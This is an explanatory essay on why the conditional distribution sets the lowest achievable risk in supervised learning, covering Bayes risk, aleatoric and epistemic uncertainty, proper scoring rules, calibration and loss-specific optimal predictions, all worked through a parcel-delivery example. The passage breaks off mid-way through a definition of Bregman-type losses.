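# The conditional distribution as the best any model can achieve in supervised learning

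## Predicting an output from an input when the input does not settle it

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to predict an output from an input, using examples that contain both. The input might be a photograph and the output the name of the animal in it, or the input might be a blood test and the output whether the patient has a certain disease. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025) gives an example from physics, in which the input is the energy that a particle leaves in each sensor of a detector and the output is whether the particle was an electron or a proton.

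Often the input does not settle the output. Two patients can have identical blood tests when only one of them has the disease. A program that sees only the test has to give both the same answer, so if it must answer yes or no, it will be wrong about one of them. More training examples or computing power will not change this. The program can still learn how often each output occurs with a given input. Statisticians call this the conditional distribution of the output given the input, and it is the most anyone can predict from that input.

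### Cases, inputs and outputs

Let x stand for the input and y for the output. The program starts with a training set of n past cases, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ). It then receives the x of a new case and has to predict the y.

Old cases can help predict a new one only if something connects them. The usual assumption is that every case, old or new, is an independent draw from one joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often each combination of input and output occurs. This distribution is unknown, as *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) notes in describing the setting, and the program has only the sample. The assumption is strong. It does not hold exactly when physicists train a model on simulated particles and apply it to real ones, because no simulation is perfect.

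The joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · f(y|x)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and the conditional distribution f(y|x) is how probable each output is among cases with input x. Only the factor f(y|x) matters for prediction, because once we know the new case's x, it makes no difference whether that x is common or rare.

### A parcel and the weather

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many hours a delivery will take, and the only input it records is the distance x from the depot to the address. For one address, a delivery takes 2 hours on average in dry weather, with a variance of 0.1 (the average squared distance from the mean, in squared hours), and 3 hours on average in rain, with a variance of 0.2. It rains half the time, and the firm doesn't record the weather, so f(y|x) for this address is an equal mixture of the distributions of delivery times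 in dry weather and in rain.

The conditional mean μ(x) is the average output among cases that share x:

μ(x) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 hours

The conditional variance σ²(x) is the average squared distance of the output from μ(x), and it has two parts. Deliveries differ among themselves even when the weather is the same, which contributes the average of the two variances, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. On top of that, the dry average and the rainy average each lie half an hour from 2.5, which contributes 0.5 × (2 − 2.5)² + 0.5 × (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25. Together:

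σ²(x) = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40

The square root is about 0.63 hours, so a typical delivery time differs from the mean by about 38 minutes. Well over half of the variance comes from rain. This part isn't random to a driver who can see the rain, but a predictor given only the distance cannot separate it from chance variation.

An output can be a category instead of a number. The firm may also want to know whether the recipient will be at home, and at this address the recipient is out with probability 0.3. The conditional distribution is then a pair of probabilities, 0.3 for "out" and 0.7 for "in". Predicting a category is called classification, and predicting a number is called regression.

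### Loss and risk

To compare predictors, the firm needs a penalty for error. The penalty on a single prediction is called the loss. When the output is a number, the common choice is the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the predicted value. If the firm promises 2.5 hours and the parcel takes 3.1, the loss is 0.36. When the output is a category, the simplest choice is a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

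The loss on one case is weak evidence of how good a predictor is, since any predictor can do badly on a single case. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss over new cases from p(x, y). Nobody knows p(x, y), so nobody can compute the risk directly. In practice, people compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a sample. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats risk as a property of the population and empirical risk as a property of the sample.

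The average loss on a few examples can fall below the lowest achievable expected loss. Suppose the firm predicts 2.5 hours for three parcels to the example address, and they take 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3 hours. The losses are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.64, which average 0.27. The expected loss of this prediction at that address is 0.40, the conditional variance. The average is lower because these three delivery times happened to be close to the prediction.

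A program can take this much further by memorising its training cases. If no two of them share an input, its empirical risk on the training set is zero, yet it may have learned nothing of use for the next parcel. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares selecting a predictor on its training data to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen. So a training score below 0.40 would not show that the firm had beaten any limit, because the limit applies to the risk and not to the empirical risk.

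### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains in the output once the input is known. A numerical output has aleatoric uncertainty at x whenever σ²(x) is greater than zero. For categories, the usual measure is the entropy of the conditional distribution, −Σ f(y|x) log f(y|x), which is zero when one category is certain and largest when all are equally probable. A categorical output has aleatoric uncertainty whenever this entropy is positive. At the example address, the delivery time has a variance of 0.40, and whether the recipient is out has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

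Epistemic uncertainty is the rest of a predictor's uncertainty, and it comes from not knowing f(y|x). A manager with three deliveries on file knows only roughly whether the average for the address is 2.5 hours or 2.8. With three thousand on file, the manager would know the average to within a couple of minutes, but the times for individual parcels would vary as much as before. In *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, aleatoric uncertainty is likewise the uncertainty that someone with perfect knowledge of the true conditional distribution would still face.

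Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate two reasons a prediction can be fifty-fifty. A person can do no better than even odds when predicting whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. A person who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether the word *kichwa* means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary.

The terms *aleatoric* and *epistemic* are older than machine learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, gloss them as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge"; *alea* is Latin for a die. People who assess the risk of rare disasters were already using both terms in the 1990s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite a 1996 paper by Hora for the distinction, and the safety assessment of a US nuclear waste repository from the same year relied on it. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*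 explains that the analysts separated the chance of disruptions at the site over 10,000 years ("aleatory", in the engineers' spelling) from their own uncertainty about many of the inputs ("epistemic").

Earthquake engineers soon disagreed about whether the split was real. A US committee on seismic hazard had asked analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty strictly separate, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* replied that the split depends on the analyst's model. An analyst can model a region's earthquakes as random events, or as coming from a set of faults whose number and positions are unknown. The total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same either way, but much more of it counts as epistemic in the model with faults. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) drew the pragmatic conclusion that an uncertainty is epistemic if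 the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

Machine-learning researchers took up the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in the early 2010s. Bickford Smith and colleagues date the terms' spread to Gal's work in 2016 and Kendall and Gal's work on computer vision in 2017. By 2024, a new preprint with both words in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day, according to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from ICLR, one of the field's main conferences.

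The engineers' dispute over these terms applies here too. If the courier firm started recording the weather, some of its aleatoric uncertainty would vanish. *JUCAL* acknowledges that extra measurements change the problem because they change x. Defining aleatoric uncertainty by σ²(x) still works, provided it is understood as relative to a particular set of inputs. For parcels, this means uncertainty given their distance, or given their distance and the weather.

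### The truth, the family and the fit

People use the word "model" loosely, and in a discussion of limits the looseness does real damage. Three things need separate names.

The conditional distribution f(y|x) is a property of the world and would be the same if nobody had ever trained a program on parcels, though people dispute whether there is always a single true one. The family is the set of candidate predictors the program may choose from, such as all straight lines or all settings of the weights in a neural network of a given size. A person picks the family, usually before training. The fitted model is the candidate that training selects using a particular data set. It may predict the whole distribution, q(y|x), or a single value, ŷ(x).

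Suppose average delivery time climbs steeply over the first few kilometres of city streets and then flattens out on the motorway, but the firm fits a straight line to 200 deliveries. Even the best straight line cannot match the curve. The firm's fitted line will also differ slightly from the best one, because it depends on which 200 deliveries the firm used. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the uncertainty about whether the chosen family of models is right "model uncertainty", and the uncertainty about how close the fitted model is to the best one in that family "approximation uncertainty". More deliveries help with approximation uncertainty. Allowing curves helps with model uncertainty, though finding the right curve may take more data. Neither changes f(y|x), so the variance at the example address stays at 0.40.

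Researchers disagree about whether the error that comes from the family is aleatoric or epistemic. Some call it aleatoric because unlimited data would not remove it while the family stays the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it epistemic because a better family could reduce it. Their label seems better here too, because it fits the definition of aleatoric uncertainty by σ²(x), which does not refer to any family. If a bad choice of family could raise the aleatoric uncertainty, the supposed limit on prediction would depend on who was predicting.

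Researchers have not settled on one usage of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. *Position* (2026) lists several meanings of aleatoric uncertainty, including the behaviour of an optimal predictor, the true variance at each input and the whole conditional distribution, while epistemic uncertainty is often "everything else". Bickford Smith and colleagues think two words are too few for all these quantities. In particular, they object to mixing the spread in the data with the spread that a trained model predicts, because the two can differ. The objection is sound, and it's a good reason to write f(y|x) for the distribution of the data and q(y|x) for the model's prediction.

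### The benchmark

With these terms in place, the central claim is short: f(y|x) is the best any model can achieve.

The claim applies only to models that use x alone, so a rival firm that also records the weather can predict better without contradicting it. It concerns risk, the expected loss over new cases, so a model that beats f(y|x) in one lucky week does not refute it. It also doesn't guarantee that any model will reach f(y|x). A courier firm with a poor model family and 200 deliveries may always fall well short. The claim needs a proof because it is not obvious that no forecast could do better on average than the true probabilities.

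Statisticians who study deficient data use f(y|x) as a reference point. Real data sets leave out variables that matter, contain wrong measurements and labels, and lose some records more often than others. Every model makes some unavoidable errors, so the harm from these defects is hard to judge from a model's errors alone. Statisticians can instead ask how far a given defect moves a model away from f(y|x). If the firm's drivers tend to forget to log deliveries when it is raining, the logs will underrepresent rainy deliveries, and the effect of the missing records is the distance between what a model trained on those logs learns and f(y|x).

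## Why no predictor can beat the conditional distribution

The proof uses nothing more advanced than averages. It finds the best prediction for a single input, then averages over all possible inputs.

### The proof

Fix an input x, say the distance to the example address, where the recipient is out with probability 0.3. A rule whose only input is x has to give the same response every time this x comes up, because it has no way to tell one such case from another. Call that response an action, a. It can be a category, a number or a whole probability forecast. The expected loss of the action at x is

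R(x, a) = Σ f(y|x) · L(y, a)

where L(y, a) is the loss when the output turns out to be y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs (for a continuous output it becomes an integral). If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, answering "in" has an expected loss of 0.3 and answering "out" has 0.7. The best the firm can do at this address is 0.3.

Choosing at random does not help. If the firm answers "out" on a random 30% of deliveries, to match the true frequency, it will be wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The expected loss of any random mixture of the two answers is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7, so it cannot be less than 0.3.

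Now let x vary. Write a*(x) for the action with the lowest expected loss at x, and t(x) for the action that some other rule takes there. At every x, R(x, t(x)) is at least R(x, a*(x)), so the same holds after averaging over inputs:

Σ p(x) · R(x, t(x)) ≥ Σ p(x) · R(x, a*(x))

The left side is the risk of the rule t. The right side depends only on the data distribution and the loss, not on t. Statisticians call it the Bayes risk and call a* the Bayes-optimal predictor. No rule based on x alone can have a lower risk, whatever its model family, training data or hardware.

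When the loss is the share of wrong classifications, the Bayes risk is called the Bayes error. With two classes, the best prediction at x is the more probable class, so the error there is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the Bayes error is the average of that smaller probability over inputs. Suppose the firm also delivers to an address where the recipient is out with probability 0.8. The best prediction there is "out", which is wrong 20% of the time. If the two addresses receive equally many parcels, the Bayes error is the average of 0.2 and the first address's 0.3, which is 0.25.

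*Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for probability forecasts in the same way, by conditioning on x, and calls f(y|x) the "oracle" prediction. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) splits the risk at each input into the Bayes risk and the excess risk, which it calls the regret. The firm that guesses "out" 30% of the time has a regret of 0.12 at the example address. A better rule would remove this regret, but no rule using only the distance would remove the other 0.30, which is the Bayes risk.

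The proof shows that a* exists as a standard of comparison but gives no method for finding it from data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the optimal predictor as statistically and computationally out of reach in most learning settings.

### Results that seem to beat the limit

The argument assumes that the predictor's only information about y is x, that new cases follow the same f(y|x) as the benchmark, and that success means low expected loss. Each assumption can fail in practice, and a model can then appear to beat the conditional distribution.

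Leaked information can make a model appear to beat the limit. Suppose the firm's records have a column for the date of the second delivery attempt, which stays blank unless the first attempt failed. A model trained and tested with this column would predict absences perfectly, but it would be useless because the column is always blank on the morning of the first attempt. Developers can also leak the answers by training a model on the test cases. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a test score near or beyond the limit may be a sign of such training.

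Extra information can also be legitimate, as when the firm starts to record the weather. The limit for distance and weather is never worse than the limit for distance alone, because the firm can still use any rule based only on distance. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, connect this to the statistician David Blackwell's ordering, in which one observation is more informative than another if it has a lower Bayes risk for every loss. They also show that an observation affects the Bayes risk only through the conditional distribution it leads to, so the firm loses nothing by treating two distances with the same f(y|x) as one.

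If the distribution changes, so does the lowest error rate any model can achieve. During a holiday week, the recipient at the example address might be out with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. A model that always answers "in" would then be wrong 10% of the time, below the old limit of 30%, without having learned anything. The old conditional distribution would also no longer be the best forecast. Gressmann and colleagues warn that on inputs unlike any in the training data, both a model's predictions and its estimates of its own uncertainty may be wildly inaccurate.

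The proof compares actions under one fixed f(y|x), so it does not cover forecasts that change the distribution. For example, if drivers skipped every address with a forecast absence probability of 1 and logged the stop as "recipient out", that forecast would always come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that influence their own outcomes, and includes an example in which the forecaster manipulates events towards easier problems.

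The third way to seem to beat the limit is luck. Suppose the Bayes error is 0.3 and the firm tests an optimal rule on 100 new deliveries. The share of errors has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046. The rule has a 16% chance of making 25 errors or fewer, which would put its measured error rate well below the limit. If twenty firms each ran such a test on their own deliveries, the chance that at least one would measure an error rate of 25% or lower is about 97%. With 10,000 deliveries the standard deviation falls to 0.0046, and a measured error rate of 25% would be strong evidence that the result was not due to luck alone.

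Because the proof assumes that forecasts are judged by expected loss, it also does not cover some common scores. Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. This score is a ratio of averages, so the proof, which treats each input separately, does not apply. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that a forecaster can generally improve an expected skill score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. For one common skill score, the benefit becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

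### Why the benchmark is a whole distribution

The best action depends on the loss, but the conditional distribution is the benchmark for every loss. R(x, a) always uses the same f(y|x), and only L changes. Someone who knows the conditional distribution can therefore work out the best action for any loss, including one that nobody had thought of when the data were collected.

Suppose for simplicity that delivery times at the example address follow a normal distribution in each kind of weather. To minimize expected squared error, the firm should predict the mean, 2.5 hours. To minimize expected absolute error, it should predict the median, about 2.41 hours. If the penalty for each hour late is nineteen times the penalty for each hour early, it should predict about 3.57 hours, the time within which 95% of deliveries arrive. All three predictions come from the same distribution, but none of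 them alone determines the other two.

A model that has learned only the mean of an outcome cannot supply its median. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. Its mean is 0.54 (the paper misprints this as 0.45) and its median is 0.83. An outcome that always equals 0.54 has the same mean, but its median is 0.54.

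With two categories, the probability of "out" gives the whole distribution, but a yes-or-no answer still loses most of that information. Suppose the firm can send a parcel to a locker for an extra £1.20, and that a failed delivery costs £6. At the example address the expected cost of trying the door is 0.3 × £6 = £1.80, so the locker is cheaper. For a small parcel whose failed delivery costs only £2, the expected cost is £0.60 and the driver should try the door. The firm can make both decisions from the probability of 0.3, but not from the answer "probably in", which is the same for both parcels. The probability would still be enough if the locker company changed its prices.

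Gopalan and colleagues give a medical example: the chance that someone has an infectious disease affects whether they should go for a walk or go to work in a nursing home, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. For each loss, they define a function that turns the true probability into the best action. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses this function to explain why the true probabilities are optimal for every loss. The function picks the action with the lowest expected loss at each x, so the average loss over x is also as low as possible. A predictor that can serve many losses this way without retraining is called an "omnipredictor". Omnipredictors that can be trained in practice have weaker guarantees. Gopalan and colleagues guarantee only that theirs will do nearly as well as the best member of a chosen family, for a broad class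 of losses.

### Scores for probability forecasts

If the firm wants forecasts instead of decisions, it needs a scoring rule, a loss S(q, y) that compares a forecast q(y|x) with the output that occurs. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who knows the true distribution can score better on average by reporting a different one.

Suppose the firm pays its forecaster according to the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. This seems fair, since a forecaster who put 0.9 on the right outcome did better than one who put 0.6 on it. At the example address, the honest forecast of 0.3 for "out" earns 0.3 when the recipient is out and 0.7 when the recipient is in, so on average it earns

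0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

A forecast of 0 scores 0 when the recipient is out and 1 when the recipient is in, an average of 0.70. In general, a forecast of q scores 0.7 − 0.4q on average, so the best strategy is to claim certainty that the recipient will be in. Gneiting and Raftery call this reward the linear score and show that it has the same fault for continuous outcomes, where a forecaster gains by concentrating probability around the most likely values.

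A scoring rule is proper if honesty is always an optimal strategy. Written as a penalty, the condition is that for every true distribution f and every forecast q,

Σ f(y) · S(q, y) ≥ Σ f(y) · S(f, y)

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when q = f. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.) According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

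Waghmare and Ziegel also show that a scoring rule is proper exactly when, for every joint distribution of inputs and outputs, forecasting f(y|x) at each x gives the lowest possible risk. So the conditional distribution is guaranteed to be the best *forecast* only under a proper rule. This doesn't contradict the proof, because knowing f(y|x) is always enough to act optimally, even when reporting it isn't optimal. Under the linear score, for example, the best action is to report 0 when the true probability is below one half, so the forecaster needs to know which side of one half the probability is on.

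Improper rules are easy to invent by accident. Around the turn of the century, some statisticians compared models with a criterion that adds the forecast's variance to its squared error. They had a sensible aim, which was to penalize vague forecasts. At the example address, the true conditional distribution has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.40, so forecasting it gives an expected penalty of 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. A forecast with the same mean and zero variance has an expected penalty of only 0.40. Gneiting and Raftery conclude that anyone trying to do well on this criterion will hide all uncertainty.

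Classification error is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. Any forecast for "out" below one half leads to the answer "in", so at the example address the true probability of 0.3 and false forecasts such as 0.1 and 0.49 all give the Bayes error of 30%. A model with the lowest possible error rate may therefore have learned much less than f(y|x).

### Entropy plus divergence

The logarithmic loss, or log loss, is the penalty −log q(y|x): the less probability the forecast gave to the actual output, the larger the penalty. Its expected value at x splits into two terms, which one gets by adding and subtracting Σ f log f:

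−Σ f(y|x) log q(y|x) = −Σ f(y|x) log f(y|x) + Σ f(y|x) log [f(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the conditional distribution, which does not involve q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the forecast is from the truth. It is never negative. To see this, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/f gives

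Σ f log (q/f) ≤ Σ f · (q/f − 1) = Σ q − Σ f ≤ 0

where the sums run over the outputs that can occur. The left side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q = f. Log loss is therefore strictly proper. Averaged over inputs, the entropy term becomes the conditional entropy of the output given the input, and this is the Bayes risk for log loss.

At the example address, the entropy is −0.3 log 0.3 − 0.7 log 0.7 = 0.611 nats. (Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; 0.611 nats equals the 0.88 bits given earlier.) A forecaster who predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.082 nats, is the divergence, the only part of the loss that better forecasting could remove.

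The score that Brier proposed works the same way. For two categories, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with "out" counting as 1 and "in" as 0. A forecast of q for "out" has an expected score of

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

The honest forecast scores 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, an excess of 0.04. (Some authors add up the squared differences for both categories, which doubles all these numbers.)

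| Forecast for "out" | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss in nats (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.3 (the truth) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The forecast of 0 is best under the linear score, but its expected log loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the recipient being out, which happens 30% of the time.

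Every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores splits in this way, into an entropy that depends only on f and a divergence that is zero when q = f. *Position* starts its analysis of epistemic uncertainty from the same identity. The entropies and divergences differ between rules, so two rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose one model forecasts 0.05 for the example address and another forecasts 0.6. Their excess Brier scores are 0.063 and 0.090, so the first model is better by that rule. Their excess log losses are 0.324 and 0.184, so the second is better by log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and they see no alternative to choosing a rule that suits the application. f(y|x) is the only forecast that proper rules never rank below another, which makes it a good reference point, since any other would depend on the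 choice of scoring rule.

A score alone does not show how much of it is entropy. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities might be nearly perfect if the outcome is hard to predict, or poor if a perfect forecaster would have scored close to 0.

### Calibration is a weaker standard

People often judge probability forecasts by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases given a forecast of 0.3, and likewise for every other forecast value. Calibration is a reasonable goal, but it is easy to confuse with forecasting the true conditional probabilities.

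Suppose the firm delivers equally often to two addresses at different distances, and the recipients are out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. A forecaster who predicts 0.3 for both is perfectly calibrated, because recipients are out 30% of the time across the two addresses. The expected Brier score of these forecasts is 0.21. Predicting 0.1 for one address and 0.5 for the other would give expected scores of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The first forecaster's score is therefore 0.04 worse than the best possible, and no check of calibration would show this gap.

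The error rate would not show it either. Both forecasters can answer "in" everywhere and be wrong 30% of the time, which is the Bayes error for these two addresses. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a similar classifier that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, but gives the wrong probability at every input. They also describe a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of people a risk of 0.6. Everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, but only 20% of another, so the average is a poor guide for a patient deciding about surgery.

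The excess risk of a forecast under a strictly proper rule is the sum of a calibration loss and a grouping loss. The calibration loss comes from forecasts that do not match the actual frequencies among the inputs that receive them. The grouping loss comes from giving the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. For the lazy forecaster, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.04, and adding the unavoidable 0.17 gives the score of 0.21. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that grouping loss can arise easily because a model can ignore parts of the input and still be well calibrated. Ushio and colleagues use the extreme case, a model that ignores the input completely and always forecasts the overall frequency, to show that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for matching the true probabilities.

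A calibrated forecast equals the true conditional probability of the outcome given the forecast itself. Someone who had only the lazy forecaster's 0.3, and not the address, could not improve on it. The firm has the address, so it can achieve a lower expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

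Gopalan and colleagues call calibration by itself "a very weak property" and build their omnipredictors on a stricter condition called multicalibration. Roughly, the forecasts must be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups, such as long-distance deliveries or deliveries to flats. The more finely the subgroups divide the inputs, the less the forecasts can average over cases that differ. If every input had its own subgroup, the only calibrated forecast would be f(y|x).

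## Why the conditional mean minimises squared error

Most regression models output one number for each input rather than a distribution, and developers usually train them to minimise squared error. The number with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean μ(x), which is 2.5 hours at the example address. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and also gives the exact increase in expected squared error from predicting any other number.

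### The derivation

Fix an input x and let a be any prediction. Write Y for the output of a case that has not yet happened. Adding and subtracting μ(x) gives

Y − a = (Y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − a)

and squaring both sides gives three terms:

(Y − a)² = (Y − μ(x))² + 2(μ(x) − a)(Y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − a)²

Now average over all cases that share x. The first term becomes σ²(x), by the definition of the conditional variance. The last term doesn't contain Y, so averaging leaves it unchanged. In the middle term, 2(μ(x) − a) is a fixed number once x is fixed, so it comes outside the average:

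2(μ(x) − a) · E[Y − μ(x) | x] = 2(μ(x) − a) · (μ(x) − μ(x)) = 0

This cross term vanishes because deviations from an average always cancel out. What remains is

E[(Y − a)² | x] = σ²(x) + (a − μ(x))²

The prediction a appears only in the second term, which is zero when a = μ(x) and positive otherwise. If the firm promises 3 hours at the example address, its expected squared error is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, compared with 0.40 if it promises 2.5 hours. The average of σ²(x) over inputs is the Bayes risk for squared error, and the average of (ŷ(x) − μ(x))² is the excess risk of a predictor ŷ.

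The cross term vanishes only if the prediction doesn't depend on the Y it is meant to predict. A program that has memorised its training cases breaks this condition, because on those cases a = Y. The cross term is then −2(Y − μ(x))², which averages −2σ²(x), and the three terms add up to σ²(x) − 2σ²(x) + σ²(x) = 0. So zero training error doesn't contradict the formula.

### The residual and the geometry

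The residual Y − μ(X) is the part of the output that the best prediction misses. (The capital X means that the input now varies too.) Let h(X) be any function of the input with finite variance. For cases that share x, h(x) is a fixed number and the residual averages zero, so their product averages zero. This holds at every x, and therefore

E[(Y − μ(X)) · h(X)] = 0

The residual is uncorrelated with every function of X, however complicated.

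This has a geometric reading. Treat random quantities as vectors, with E[UV] as the dot product of U and V, so that the squared length of U is E[U²]. The predictions that use only X form a flat surface, like a tabletop, and Y is a point above it. The nearest point on the table is the one directly below Y, which is μ(X), and the residual is the vertical line between them. For any other prediction ŷ(X), Pythagoras' theorem gives

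E[(Y − ŷ(X))²] = E[(Y − μ(X))²] + E[(μ(X) − ŷ(X))²]

which is the earlier formula averaged over inputs.

Modellers use this when they check residuals for patterns. Suppose the firm's straight line is on average 0.3 hours too low for medium distances, which make up a fifth of its deliveries. The residuals are then correlated with the function of the input that equals 1 for medium distances and 0 elsewhere. Adding 0.3 hours to those forecasts lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, whereas no such correction can improve μ(x).

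The residual can be uncorrelated with X and still depend on it. For example, if delivery times vary more on long routes, the distance predicts the size of the residual but not its sign. The residual can also be correlated with variables outside X. At the example address, it averages +0.5 hours in rain and −0.5 hours in dry weather, but a model that doesn't receive the weather as an input cannot use this.

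### Other losses have other best predictions

If an input has five equally likely outputs, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10, their mean is 3. Predicting 3 gives squared errors of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 49, which average 12.4. Predicting the median, 1, gives an average squared error of 16.4. The difference is 4, or (1 − 3)², which matches the formula. The median does have a lower average absolute error, 2.0 compared with 2.8 for the mean.

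The median minimises expected absolute error because each extra unit of error adds the same amount to the loss, however large the error already is. If the prediction rises slightly, the loss increases for every output below it and decreases by the same amount for every output above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest when half the probability lies on either side of the prediction, which makes the prediction the median. If the 10 became 100, the mean would rise from 3 to 21, but the median would still be 1.

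For a chosen level τ between 0 and 1, the pinball loss is τ per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high. The expected loss is smallest at the τ-quantile, the value with a share τ of the probability below it. The median is the case τ = 0.5. With τ = 0.9, the loss per unit is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high, and the best prediction for the five outputs is 10.

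Under 0-1 loss, which defines the Bayes error, the best choice is the most probable class. If the five outputs were category labels, the best prediction would be category 1, with an error rate of 0.4, while predicting category 3 would always be wrong.

| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Pinball loss, τ = 0.9 | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median, most probable) | 16.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
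| 3 (mean) | 12.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 (0.9-quantile) | 61.4 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The Huber loss is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, which makes it popular when outliers are a concern. Its best prediction is a compromise between the mean and the median. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats this prediction as a summary in its own right, called the Huber functional. For the five outputs, with the switch at an error of 2, it is 1.75. A developer who replaces squared error with Huber loss to make training more stable therefore also changes what the model will predict, unless the distribution is symmetric.

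A forecaster who knows the true distribution can score worse than an uninformed one when the loss doesn't match the summary being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician knew the process and forecast the true conditional mean each day, while the optimist always forecast 5 and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 compared with 0.97. The asset's distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean, and by absolute error a constant near zero did slightly better than the mean. When the statistician forecast the median instead, the absolute error fell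 to 0.86.

Businesses often use the absolute percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the actual value. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. The best prediction under this measure is the median of a reweighted distribution in which each output y counts in proportion to 1/y, so forecasters judged by it benefit from guessing low. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or naming the summary they should report and scoring them with a loss that fits it.

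No loss has the variance as its best prediction for every distribution. If one did, a prediction of 0 would be best for parcels that always take 2 hours and also for parcels that always take 3 hours, since both groups have a variance of 0. It would also be best for an equal mixture of the groups, because the expected loss on the mixture is the average of the expected losses on the groups. But the variance of the mixture is 0.25. A similar argument rules out conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the outcomes in the worst few per cent of cases. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes, however, that a forecaster can be scored on the mean and variance together. To estimate the variance, the firm can train one model to predict Y and another to predict Y², both with squared error. At the example address these would approach 2.5 and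 6.65, giving a variance of 6.65 − 2.5² = 0.40.

### The losses whose best prediction is the mean

Squared error is not the only loss whose best prediction is the mean. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never curves downwards, and define

B(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a)

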